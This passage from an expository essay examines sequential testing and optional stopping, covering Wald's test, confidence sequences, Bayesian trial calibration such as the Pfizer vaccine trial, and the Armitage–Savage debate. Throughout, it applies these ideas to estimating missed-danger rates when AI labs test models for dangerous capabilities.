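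The ratio in favour of the safe rate starts at 1, and each failure by the model multiplies it by 1.1. If the model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 17.4 after 30 attempts and 19.2 after 31, which passes the threshold of 19 at which the lab clears the model. A single success divides the ratio by ten, so the failures must multiply it by 190 instead of 19. That takes 56 failures, or 57 attempts in all. With two successes, clearing the model takes 82 attempts, unless the lab has already flagged it as dangerous, which happens if the second success comes by attempt 19.

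The rule limits the missed-danger rate because every record on which the lab clears a model is at least 19 times as probable at a 1% success rate as at 10%. The total probability of these records cannot exceed 1 at a 1% rate, so it cannot exceed 1/19, or 5.3%, at a 10% rate. This holds however long the records are, so the lab can look at the results often without raising this limit. The actual missed-danger rate in this example is 5.0%.

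A Bayesian who considered only these two rates and initially thought them equally likely would reach a 95% posterior probability for one of them exactly when Wald's test stops. But with the uniform prior, the Bayesian rule exceeded its 5% figure because much of that prior's weight was on success rates far above 10%. The prior gives little weight to models at exactly 10%, which are the hardest dangerous models to catch.

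Wald's test also saves attempts. To achieve both error rates with a fixed sample, the lab would need 61 attempts and would clear the model if it succeeded at most twice. With Wald's test, a model whose true rate is 1% needs about 40 attempts on average, and a model with a 10% rate has a 58% chance of being caught within the first 19. The test is less helpful for rates between the two it compares. At a rate of about 4%, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio is zero, and the test could easily reach either verdict. A lab that would worry about a 4% rate should therefore set its dangerous hypothesis below 10%.

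### Concluding that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's approach to AI evaluation. In current practice, one clear success shows that a model can do something, but a run of failures shows only that it does not do it often. They therefore ask when testers may conclude, from the number of attempts and successes, that a model's success rate is below a stated threshold.

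The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the threshold. If a model never succeeds, testers need 29 attempts to conclude at the 5% level that its success rate is below 10%. They need 299 attempts for a threshold of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that a Wald-style sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed sample but needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. In the example above, the reduction from 61 attempts to about 40 is roughly a third.

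They also apply their methods to published evaluations and find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. An underpowered test has too little chance of supporting its intended conclusion even if that conclusion is true. For instance, a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten out of ten attempts 35% of the time, so ten straight failures are weak evidence against that rate under any stopping rule.

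Testers usually look for several capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong even if they look only once at each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the tolerated error rate by the number of capabilities. If the total is 5% and there are ten capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% error rate, and the number of failures needed to rule out a 10% success rate rises from 29 to 51. They also adapt the Simes procedure, which uses all the p-values together and can be less strict.

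A lab needs such a correction if it publishes ten separate findings of absence and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. If it instead releases the model only when each of the ten tests finds its capability absent, no correction is needed. The lab would release a dangerous model by mistake only if it missed every dangerous capability the model has, and the chance of missing any given one is already at most 5%.

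### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

Wald's test produces a decision, but a lab may want a range of plausible success rates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value in 95% of repetitions if the sample size was fixed in advance. A 95% *confidence sequence* provides a new interval after every attempt, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%, however long the test runs. This limit still holds if testers stop because of what the interval shows, or extend a test they had planned to end. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the idea to work by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967.

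Testers can build a confidence sequence by placing a separate bet against each possible success rate. For a candidate rate m, they take the probability of the recorded sequence of successes and failures, averaged evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, and divide it by the probability of the same sequence at m. This ratio starts at 1. If m is the true rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next attempt equals its current value. The ratio is also never negative, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The testers exclude every m for which the ratio has reached 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

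For two successes and 18 failures, the confidence sequence runs from 0.4% to 41%, while the 95% credible interval runs from 3% to 30%. Both calculations average the likelihood over a uniform prior, but the confidence sequence is wider because it has to cover the true rate, whatever it is, at every possible stopping point. If the model never succeeds, an ordinary two-sided, fixed-sample interval excludes a 10% success rate after 36 attempts, while the confidence sequence needs 69. Labs that know roughly when they will look can get narrower intervals with group-sequential boundaries.

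Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use confidence sequences to estimate a model's average benchmark score without asking every question. Their method uses earlier models' answers to predict how likely the new model is to get each question right, then chooses the questions expected to narrow the interval fastest. If the predictions are poor, the interval is still valid but narrows more slowly.

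On some of Hsu and Shekhar's datasets, picking questions at random with equal probability did better than the adaptive rules. They attribute this to accumulating prediction errors and to rules that concentrate on a few questions, which give others a very small chance of selection. When the method picks one of those unlikely questions, it has to give the answer a large weight, so it must bet cautiously throughout. This is a reason to begin a dangerous-capability test with equal-probability selection, particularly when the new model may differ from its predecessors.

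Hait examines how much precision a lab loses when it wants separate results for different groups of tasks, such as safety categories or languages. If the lab needs only one average, it can pool all its attempts into a single confidence sequence. If it wants a valid interval for each category and then combines them, the combined interval is wider. In Hait's benchmark case, with nine equally weighted categories and similar variation in each, the combined interval is at least three times as wide, so matching the pooled interval's precision would take at least nine times as many attempts.

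### Bayesian drug trials with controlled error rates

Drug regulators have had to decide how to handle Bayesian trials in which the company also wants to look at the results early. Pfizer's solution in the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine trial was to make the main analysis Bayesian but choose thresholds that limited a frequentist error rate.

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness compared with a placebo. Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2021) describes a trial meant to show that efficacy was above 30%. The vaccine and placebo groups were the same size, so at exactly 30% efficacy, about 41% of the people who fell ill would be in the vaccine group. Each case of illness was like an attempt in a capability test, with two possible outcomes, vaccine group or placebo group, and an unknown probability of the first.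 Pfizer gave this probability a Beta prior with parameters 0.700102 and 1, which has a mean of 41%.

Pfizer's plan allowed four interim looks and a final analysis. Pfizer could declare success only if the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30% was above 0.995 at an interim look or above 0.986 at the final analysis. It chose these thresholds to keep the overall chance of a false success below 2.5%.

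| Total cases | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Posterior threshold | Chance of declaring success at this look if efficacy is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| 62 | 15 | 0.995 | 0.3% |
| 92 | 25 | 0.995 | 0.2% |
| 120 | 35 | 0.995 | 0.2% |
| 164 | 53 | 0.986 | 0.7% |

The overall chance of a false success was 2.1%. A posterior probability of 0.990 would have counted as success at the final analysis but not at an interim one, although it would have represented the same degree of belief at both.

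Pfizer skipped the look at 32 cases for operational reasons and left the other thresholds unchanged, which was safe because skipping a look removes an opportunity for error. The interim analysis took place at 94 cases, as Castaneda reported in Clinical Trials Arena, and showed an efficacy of about 90%, above the 62.7% needed at 92 cases. The final analysis included eight cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The posterior probability was above 0.9999, so adjusting the thresholds did not affect the conclusion.

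The published estimate of efficacy was 95%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. Pfizer calculated the interval from the prior and the data, adjusting for how long each group had been observed. The interim looks changed the standard for declaring success, but Pfizer did not adjust the estimate or widen the interval because of them.

Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025), in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities*, observe that experimenters who base decisions on posteriors often still choose their sample sizes and thresholds to control frequentist error rates. In the capability example, if the Bayesian lab with a uniform prior clears models when the posterior probability of danger falls below 2.5%, instead of 5%, its missed-danger rate over three looks drops from 9.8% to 5.0%.

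The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) describes a typical Bayesian criterion for success: the posterior probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum must itself exceed some threshold. One way to choose the threshold is to *calibrate* it to the false-positive rate, usually 2.5%. The FDA suggests this calibration for complex adaptive trials and for trials whose priors express a lack of relevant information. Companies that plan interim looks should specify a criterion for each look. If they calibrate, they can set these criteria to control the false-positive rate across all the looks.

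The FDA does not require every Bayesian trial to be calibrated to the false-positive rate. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew beforehand, a company may propose to interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% probability of none. If the FDA agrees that the trial needs no calibration, the company must instead show how the trial would perform if effects were drawn from various plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. One measure is how often the drug really works in simulated trials with a positive result. The FDA warns that the choice of prior matters more when an early look makes the effective sample small.

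The guidance also describes keeping the threshold constant by using a *sceptical prior*, which gives little probability to large benefits. This pulls early estimates towards zero, so a lucky start is less likely to end the trial. The equivalent for a capability test would be a prior that gives more probability to high success rates. Such a prior keeps the error rate down, but it also changes the posterior that the lab reports.

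### Do Bayesians need to adjust?

Statisticians disagree about whether these adjustments belong in a Bayesian analysis. Massonnaud and colleagues quote Donald Berry, who wrote, "There is no penalty for continual data analysis with the possibility of stopping", and reply that non-specialists easily misread such statements. Berry claims that the false-positive rate is the wrong thing to worry about, but readers may conclude that it does not rise with repeated looks.

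Zhou and Ji think that the two sides often mean different things by "need". They distinguish three positions:

- On the frequentist-oriented view, a trial must limit its false-positive rate whatever method produced the analysis, so Bayesians have to adjust for interim looks.
- On the subjective Bayesian view, the design only has to express the experimenter's beliefs and values, so no adjustment is necessary.
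- On the calibrated Bayesian view, experimenters should check how their rule performs across plausible situations, and adjust it if it performs badly.

Zhou and Ji develop the calibrated view and propose judging a rule partly by its *false discovery rate*, the share of its positive verdicts that are wrong.

Massonnaud and colleagues studied the odds that a treatment is effective given a positive trial result. They drew the true effects from a prior and analysed the results with the same prior. In one such case, the odds fell from 332 to 1 with a single analysis to 22 to 1 with 500 analyses. They conclude that interim looks reduce the value of a positive result even when everyone agrees on the prior.

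A subjective Bayesian can accept those figures and still see no need to adjust. The trials stopped when the posterior probability reached 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and 22 to 1 is better than that. The single analysis did much better because most of its positive verdicts had posteriors far above the threshold.

The argument is harder to answer when people disagree about the prior. In another simulation, the experimenters used a very wide prior and looked 100 times, while the true effects were mostly close to zero. The odds that a positive verdict was right were then only 2.8 to 1, so about a quarter of the positive verdicts were wrong. Partly for this reason, Massonnaud and colleagues recommend reporting the ordinary false-positive rate. This rate is calculated for the most sceptical case, an effect of exactly zero, so it gives an upper limit that people with different priors can all accept.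 Similarly, the missed-danger rate is higher at a success rate of exactly 10% than at any larger success rate, so a regulator can rely on the rate at 10% without sharing the lab's prior.

In Zhou and Ji's view, the likelihood principle does not settle the matter, because it offers little guidance on how well a decision procedure performs overall. They construct a fully Bayesian design in which experimenters with identical data but different plans for future looks make different decisions. This is reasonable, because the value of waiting depends on what one can learn by waiting. A lab that can afford another batch of attempts may sensibly continue when a lab with the same record and the same posterior, but no money for more attempts, would have to decide.

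Bayesian and frequentist stopping rules can give similar results in practice. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist monitoring boundaries* compares them using a large trial as an example. With a neutral, weakly informative prior, a constant posterior threshold of 99% gave nearly the same stopping points as Pocock's method. A Bayesian who uses a 99% threshold instead of 95% may therefore get much of the error control that a frequentist would have calculated.

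Massonnaud and colleagues raise a further problem that affects both schools. If experimenters check the results after every observation and stop as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%, that probability will be very close to 95% whenever they stop with a positive verdict, so it mostly reflects the threshold they chose. Readers who want 99% certainty, or who care about a different size of effect, are likely to find the data inconclusive. The Bayesian lab that clears a model after 28 failures in a row has a posterior probability of just under 5% that the success rate is 10% or more. A regulator who considers even a 5% success rate dangerous would find a 23% probability, from the same posterior, that the model exceeds it.

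## What a posterior guarantees when stopping depends on results

In 1963 Leonard Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman wrote that researchers may collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven", or until their money or patience runs out. Many Bayesians have since said that their methods can handle optional stopping. Hendriksen and colleagues found three meanings of this claim: that the stopping rule does not change the posterior, that the posterior stays calibrated, and that error rates stay under control.

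### Three meanings of "handling" optional stopping

The claim about an unchanged posterior is the cancellation described earlier. It tells a reader nothing about how often such posteriors mislead.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Suppose a lab tests many models and reports a 5% probability of danger for some of them. If the lab is calibrated, 5% of those models are dangerous.

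A posterior stays calibrated under optional stopping, and Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose dangerous and safe models are equally common, and we collect every test record that is exactly three times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Each of these records comes from a safe model three times as often as from a dangerous one, so three-quarters of the models in the collection are safe. A different stopping rule might change the number of records in the collection, but not the ratio of safe to dangerous models. The proof assumes that the prior matches how often models are dangerous.

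Claims about error rates assume a fixed true success rate. Suppose a lab rejects the hypothesis that a model's success rate is exactly 10% if the data ever become 20 times as probable under an alternative as under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most 1 in 20, for the same reason that Wald's test limits its errors. But if the hypothesis covers many success rates, such as all those from 10% upwards, the limit applies only to the error rate averaged over the prior. Hendriksen and colleagues therefore call this guarantee "semi-frequentist".

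They prove that the stronger guarantee holds in some special cases. In the t-test, for example, the error limit can hold for every possible value of the unknown standard deviation, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement. A researcher may therefore stop when the evidence reaches 20 to 1 but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20. A pass-or-fail test has no comparable symmetry among the success rates that count as dangerous.

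The value of these guarantees depends on the purpose of the test. For exploratory work, Hendriksen and colleagues treat calibration and an unchanged posterior as basic sanity checks. When the stakes are high, as in a trial that decides whether a drug goes on sale, they think most researchers would want guarantees that hold whatever the truth is, because researchers choose their priors partly for convenience. Clearing an AI model as safe is a similarly high-stakes decision. If the lab derives its prior from the testing plan, it can't rely on any of the three guarantees.

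### A test that extends after one success

Posteriors can stay calibrated while error rates change, as an example with two kinds of model shows. Dangerous models succeed on 10% of attempts and safe models on 1%. The lab assigns each model a 20% prior probability of being dangerous and clears it when the posterior probability of danger is 5% or less.

The probability of danger starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. As in the example of Wald's test, which compared the same two rates, each failure divides the odds by 1.1 and each success multiplies them by 10. To clear the model, the lab needs odds of 1 to 19 or lower, about 0.053. After 16 failures in a row the odds are 0.054, and after 17 they are 0.049, a 4.7% probability of danger. If the model succeeds once, the lab needs 41 failures to clear it, or 42 attempts in all, and the probability of danger is then 4.8%.

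Under design A, the lab makes 17 attempts and clears the model if all of them fail. Design B starts the same way, but if the model succeeds exactly once, the lab runs 25 more attempts and clears the model if those all fail. If the prior is right, 200 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and the expected results are as follows:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared, out of 200 | 33 | 38 |
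| Safe models cleared, out of 800 | 674 | 764 |
| Missed-danger rate | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Share of safe models cleared | 84.3% | 95.6% |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 4.7% | 4.7% |

About 179 of the 1,000 models succeed exactly once in their first 17 attempts, and 63 of these are dangerous. On average, 4.5 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones then fail all 25 extra attempts. So 4.8% of the models that the lab clears after the extension are dangerous, which is exactly the posterior probability. Extending the test has not made the lab's stated probabilities less accurate.

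Yet a dangerous model is more likely to pass under design B, because it has a second way to pass. The missed-danger rate is the share of dangerous models that the lab clears, whereas calibration is checked across all cleared models. Design B clears about 13% more models with almost the same mix of safe and dangerous ones, so it clears more dangerous ones.

Extra data can raise the missed-danger rate without tending to mislead. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that, whichever hypothesis is true, new evidence never lowers its expected probability. For a dangerous model in this example, the posterior probability of danger averages about 59% at the end of design A and 72% at the end of design B. Most dangerous models that get the extension reveal the danger through further successes, but about 7% fail every time by chance.

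The posterior can be miscalibrated when the prior is wrong. If half of all models are dangerous but the lab still uses its 20% prior, 16.5% of the models it clears are dangerous instead of 4.7%. This figure is the same under both designs, so the error comes from the prior rather than the extension.

### The ceiling on missed danger

A lab could go further than design B and allow itself a third batch of attempts, or a tenth, but the number of dangerous models it can clear this way is limited. Out of 1,000 models, it can clear at most the 800 safe ones, plus as many dangerous ones as keep the dangerous share of cleared models within 5%. That allows 42 dangerous models, because 42 is just under 5% of 842. The missed-danger rate therefore cannot exceed 42 out of 200, or 21%.

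The same limit follows from the posterior for each record. Call the prior probability of danger q and the clearing threshold t. If the lab clears a model on record r, then

q P(r | dangerous) ÷ [q P(r | dangerous) + (1 − q) P(r | safe)] ≤ t,

which rearranges to

P(r | dangerous) ≤ [t(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − t)] × P(r | safe).

Now add up both sides over all the records on which the lab would clear a model, as in the argument for Wald's test. The left side becomes the missed-danger rate, and the safe-model probabilities on the right total at most 1. So, under any uninformative stopping rule,

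missed-danger rate ≤ t(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − t).

With q = 0.20 and t = 0.05, this is 0.04/0.19, or 21.1%. D. Kerridge published a bound of this kind in 1963 for hypotheses with equal priors, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a proof for unequal priors.

A lab gets close to the ceiling if it keeps testing each model until the posterior probability of danger falls to 5%, however long that takes. It eventually clears every safe model and just under 20% of the dangerous ones, and it goes on testing the other dangerous models forever.

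The ceiling holds even if the lab is wrong about how many models are dangerous, because the missed-danger rate depends only on how models of each kind behave. The prior still matters because the prior and the threshold together determine how much evidence the lab demands. With a prior of 50%, the ceiling is 5.3%. With a prior of 10%, it is 47%, and with a prior of 5% it is 100%, because the lab could clear every model without testing any. A regulator who wants a 5% ceiling from a lab with a 20% prior should ask for a threshold of about 1.2% or one of the designs that fix the error rate directly.

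The ceiling offers less protection when dangerous models differ from one another. Suppose half of them succeed on 10% of attempts and half on only 3%, and the lab's prior reflects this. The probability of danger now falls below 5% only after 45 attempts without a success. A lab that clears only models with no successes in 45 attempts will miss 0.9% of the dangerous models with a 10% success rate but 25% of those with a 3% rate. The average miss rate of 13% is below the ceiling, but the rate for the weaker group is above it. Hendriksen and colleagues call the guarantee semi-frequentist because of this limitation.

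The lab does even worse if it ignores the weaker group and keeps using the original example's calculation. A model with a 3% success rate then passes design A 60% of the time and design B 74% of the time. The choice of hypotheses causes the initial error, and the extension adds substantially to it.

### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Armitage's objection at the 1959 meeting seems to show that no such ceiling exists. His example uses measurements with a known spread and an unknown mean, and a flat prior that treats every real number as an equally plausible value for that mean. The 95% credible interval is then the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the same as the ordinary confidence interval.

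If the true mean is zero, the sample average gets closer to zero as data accumulate, but the standard error shrinks too. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the average will eventually be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the credible interval excludes zero is therefore certain to succeed, even though the true mean is zero. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, Mayo presents this as an unwelcome result for Bayesians who ignore the stopping rule.

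Berger and Wolpert accepted the mathematics. As Mayo notes in *Who is allowed to cheat*, they wrote that such an experimenter has persuaded a Bayesian that the mean is not zero "and has done so honestly". They considered this misleading only from a frequentist viewpoint.

Savage replied at the meeting that such an experimenter cannot be sure of succeeding. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he illustrated this with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to prove that the urn is mostly red keeps drawing balls, putting each one back, until the evidence favours red by more than ten to one. Each red ball triples the odds and each black ball divides them by three, so he needs to draw three more reds than blacks, which makes the odds 27 to 1. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that he ever gets that lead is only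 1 in 27.

Each hypothesis about the urn has a substantial prior probability, but a flat prior gives the exact value zero no probability. Savage extended his argument to an unknown mean by averaging over the prior. If the mean is negative, an experimenter has at most a one in ten chance of ever making your odds on a positive mean ten times higher. He admitted that if the mean is very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He thought you should not mind, because your prior gave very little probability to a mean so close to zero.

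Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1996, according to Fletcher, that a Bayesian avoids foregone conclusions by using a *countably additive* prior, in which the probabilities of an endless list of separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole list. A flat prior over all numbers cannot meet this condition, because it gives each stretch from one whole number to the next the same probability, which makes the total either zero or infinite. With a countably additive prior, the chance of ever multiplying a hypothesis's probability by k is at most 1/k. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 1% probability should therefore expect at most a 1 in 20 chance that any amount of testing will raise it to 20%.

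The uniform prior for a success rate is countably additive, because it covers only the values from 0 to 1. Even so, a lab could keep testing a model whose true rate is exactly 10% until the 95% credible interval excluded 10%, and it would eventually succeed. The prior guarantees coverage only on average across models. If their true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 95% of the intervals contain the true rate, whatever stopping rule the lab uses. The intervals that miss the true rate are concentrated among models whose rates are close to the value the lab was trying to exclude.

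Armitage was therefore right about what can happen at one particular value, and Savage was right about the average. A Bayesian who cares about a particular value can give it a substantial prior probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an effect is exactly zero, and that otherwise it follows a bell curve with the same spread as a single measurement. After 10 measurements, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero favours a real effect by 1.7 to 1. After 100 measurements, a result the same number of standard errors from zero favours no effect by 1.5 to 1, and after 10,000 by nearly 15 to 1. So if an experimenter needs a great many measurements to reach a significant result, that result is evidence against the effect.

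The statistician David Cox objected at the meeting that this kind of answer replaces the question of whether the data are consistent with zero with a different one. After a great many measurements, the only plausible values for the effect are zero and those in a narrow band around it, and the prior had already given that band very little probability. Savage conceded that such priors often misrepresent what people believe, but he saw this as a reason to find a better prior, not to adopt a method that is incompatible with every prior.

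### Estimates after early stopping

Early stopping also affects estimates of the success rate. Suppose a model's true rate is 5%, and the lab stops at the first success and reports the fraction of attempts that succeeded. If the first attempt succeeds, which happens 5% of the time, the lab reports 100%. If the first success comes on the second attempt, it reports 50%. For a true rate θ, the average report is

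θ ÷ (1 − θ) × ln(1/θ),

which is 15.8% for a true rate of 5%. The average is more than three times too high because a short run counts for as much as a long one. If the lab repeated the test many times and divided all its successes by all its attempts, the result would approach 5%.

Bartlett pointed out at the 1959 meeting that whether an estimate is biased depends on what one is estimating. When an experimenter stops after a set number of successes, the number of attempts per success is an unbiased estimate of 1/θ. If a model's success rate θ is 1 in 20, a lab that stops at the first success will make 20 attempts on average. But taking the reciprocal of each result gives a biased estimate of θ.

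Stopping because of failures has the opposite effect. Suppose a lab halts if a model fails its first 17 attempts and otherwise continues to 42. For a model with a 10% success rate, the average reported fraction is 9.0%. This error is much smaller, but it makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

Switching to a posterior mean does not remove the bias at a fixed true rate. With a uniform prior, a lab that stops at the first success, on attempt n, gets a posterior mean of 2/(n + 2). If the true rate is 5%, this estimate averages 18.6%, which is further from the true rate than the average of the raw fraction. Some of this error comes from the prior, which has a mean of 50%, so even with a fixed sample of 20 attempts the posterior mean would average 9.1%.

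The posterior mean is also accurate on average across models if their success rates really are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Models that first succeed on attempt n then have an average success rate of exactly 2/(n + 2), which equals the posterior mean. Those that succeed on their first attempt average 67%, although their raw fraction is 100%. Over all models, the posterior mean averages 50%, which matches the true average, while the raw fraction averages 64%. How well the posterior corrects for lucky early successes depends on how closely the prior matches the success rates of the models being tested.

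Gelman's *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* discusses a reader's question about a trial of the AIDS drug AZT. The researchers had planned to follow patients for 24 weeks but stopped after an average of about 120 days, when 19 patients on placebo had died and only one on AZT. The reader asks whether one should expect such a dramatic result to shrink with more data. Gelman considers the early stop legitimate in a Bayesian analysis, though he warns that it makes the conclusion less robust. A sceptical prior would already have shrunk the estimate.

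Fletcher lists Savage, Berger and Wolpert, and Howson and Urbach among those who have argued against the importance of bias. A lab that publishes results should avoid presenting a raw success fraction from a halted test as an ordinary average. If the lab gives the full counts and its prior, readers can calculate a posterior and try a different prior.

### Whether reliability counts once the data are in

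Mayo regards the certainty of reaching a false conclusion in Armitage's example as only an extreme case. She and Michael Kruse argue, in a passage that Fletcher quotes, that the more important problem is interpreting data in a way that does not reflect a high probability of error. In the 17-and-42 example, a model that fails its first 17 attempts gets a posterior of 4.7% under either design, so a reader who sees only the posterior cannot tell whether the missed-danger rate was 16.7% or 18.9%.

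Mayo describes an old disagreement about optional stopping with the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good. Good liked to say that a frequentist can use it to cheat, "like a gambler who leaves the table when he is ahead", but a Bayesian cannot. Mayo replied that frequentists have to report the error rate of the whole procedure, while Bayesians are free to ignore it, and asked why the lesson was not that Bayesians are allowed to cheat. Good said he had never thought of it that way.

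She also rejects the idea that frequentists must penalise researchers for what they might have done. If a researcher planned 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02, the p-value is still valid, even if the researcher might have continued after a disappointing result. By this reasoning, a lab may quote design A's missed-danger rate if its protocol fixed 17 attempts, but should quote design B's if the protocol allowed the extension, even if it never had to extend. A lab with no protocol can quote neither rate. The 21.1% ceiling still applies to it, provided its stopping was uninformative and it never clears a model with a posterior above 5%.

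In *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments*, Backe (1999) looks for common ground between Bayesians and frequentists. He defines reliability as a measure of how well a procedure is expected, before the experiment, to distinguish between hypotheses. He argues that when reliability matters to an inquiry, both camps should refuse to use some stopping rules. Fletcher objects that this does not help someone interpreting an experiment that has already used a bad rule.

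Fletcher wants reliability to affect the strength of the evidence itself. He suggests either requiring a minimum level of reliability before an experiment can support a hypothesis at all, or denying that identical data are equally good evidence when they come from experiments that differ greatly in reliability. He leaves the required levels to context. Designs A and B differ by only about two percentage points, so a fairly lenient version of the second option would treat them alike.

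He adds that many scientists already think this way. Joseph Simmons and colleagues simulated psychologists who test 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 more per group. This raised the false positive rate by about half, and they list it among several practices that make false findings easy to produce. A Bayesian could reply that these studies reported p-values, which do depend on the stopping rule.

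In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder gave a broader reply, using simulations that Etz describes in *Sunday Bayes*. In each run, a coin toss decided which of two hypotheses was true. The simulated researcher then collected data until the evidence favoured one hypothesis by ten to one or the sample reached its maximum size. This stopping rule changed how often each strength of evidence occurred. But among runs where the evidence favoured one hypothesis by a given ratio, that hypothesis was true more often than the other by the same ratio. Rouder thinks critics are wrong to judge Bayesian results "conditional on some hypothetical truth rather than conditional on data".

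This is a good answer for someone who has a posterior and trusts the prior behind it. It is less helpful to a regulator who does not share that prior and so relies on error rates. Rouder's simulations also drew their cases from the priors he used in the analysis. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) varies those simulations to examine default priors. Rouder recommends stating the stopping rule before collecting data, and he acknowledges that posterior odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information.

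Gelman agrees that a Bayesian may keep collecting data until the result is clear, but he adds two qualifications. First, the analysis must allow for change over time. If an AI model's success rate can drift during a test, for example because its servers become overloaded, then stopping based on the results makes the estimate more sensitive to that drift. Second, the stopping rule matters when researchers check whether their statistical model fits, because they must compare the data with what the same procedure would have produced if the statistical model were correct.

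Gelman blames most of the remaining trouble on people who combine Bayesian posteriors with decision rules that are not Bayesian, such as acting whenever a 95% interval excludes zero. A Bayesian should instead compare the expected losses and gains of each decision. A commenter, Cedric, replied that this comparison can itself produce a fixed threshold. If a harmful treatment loses 95 and a helpful one gains 5, using the treatment is best whenever the probability that it helps exceeds 95%. Gelman answered that real losses, in money or lives, do not jump like this when the effect crosses zero.

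They do jump in the 17-and-42 example, because it has only two kinds of model. A 5% threshold makes sense there if clearing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one. For every 1,000 models, design B clears 90 more safe ones and 4.5 more dangerous ones than design A. If each dangerous model counts as 19 safe ones, the benefit is 90 and the harm is about 86, not counting about 4,500 extra attempts. A lab with these priorities therefore gains almost nothing by extending its tests. If clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad, design B does far more harm than good, but the lab should then use a threshold of about 1%, which neither design meets.

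## When the reason for stopping is itself evidence

The guarantees above, including the unchanged posterior and the ceiling on missed danger, hold only if stopping is uninformative. Stopping is *informative* when it reveals something about the success rate that the recorded scores do not. For example, a test halted by a security alarm can be informative in this sense, and a lab that leaves the alarm out of its estimate may publish a probability of danger that is far too low.

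### Where the cancellation fails

Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition, as Fletcher restates it, splits the probability of a record into two factors:

P(record | θ, φ) = g(record | θ) × s(record | θ, φ).

The factor g is the probability of the outcomes, which is θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ in a pass-or-fail test. The factor s is the probability that the lab continued each time it did and stopped when it did. The symbol φ stands for any other unknown that affects stopping, such as server reliability. The rule is noninformative if s does not depend on θ and φ is unrelated to θ, just as the testers' patience had to be unrelated to θ in the earlier discussion.

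The stopping rule dropped out of the posterior earlier because s was the same number, D, for every success rate. If an alarm is more likely to end a test of a capable model, D depends on the success rate, and Bayes' theorem gives

p(θ | record) = p(θ) θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ D(θ) ÷ ∫ p(t) tˢ(1 − t)ᶠ D(t) dt.

D(t) now varies inside the integral, so it can no longer be factored out and cancelled. The posterior shifts towards the success rates that made stopping at that point most likely.

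Berger and Wolpert require only that the stopping probabilities not depend on θ for the data that actually occurred. Suppose staff read a transcript only after a success, and stop the test if the transcript worries them. If the model never succeeds, nobody reads a transcript, and the lab can use the ordinary posterior.

### Scores, deadlines and unscored observations

A lab that stops because of recorded scores, such as 17 failures in a row, meets this requirement. A deadline set beforehand is normally harmless too. For example, METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 was due to end after ten business days however capable the model was.

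Berger and Wolpert describe an exception. An experimenter knows that a success rate is either 49% or 51%. Results arrive about once a second if the rate is 49% and about once an hour if it is 51%. The experimenter stops at the first result to arrive after one minute. Sixty successes and failures can hardly distinguish two rates so close together, but if all 60 arrive in about a minute, the rate is almost certainly 49%. Recording the arrival times as data solves the problem. The same problem would arise in a week of capability testing if stronger models solved tasks faster and so completed more attempts.

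The textbook section *Informative stopping rules* gives an example from Roberts (1967), in which biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a catch. The size of the catch is also evidence, because a lake with more fish yields a larger catch. If the biologists know that they catch about a tenth of the fish, a catch of 50 suggests a population of about 500 before they look at any tags.

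The choice of a deadline or threshold can also be informative. Steele, whom Fletcher quotes, points out that when one person runs an experiment and another interprets it, the choice of stopping rule may reveal what the experimenter believed. If a lab books four weeks for models it suspects and one week for the rest, an outsider can treat a four-week booking as evidence that the lab suspected the model. The booking gives the lab no new evidence, because its prior already includes the suspicion.

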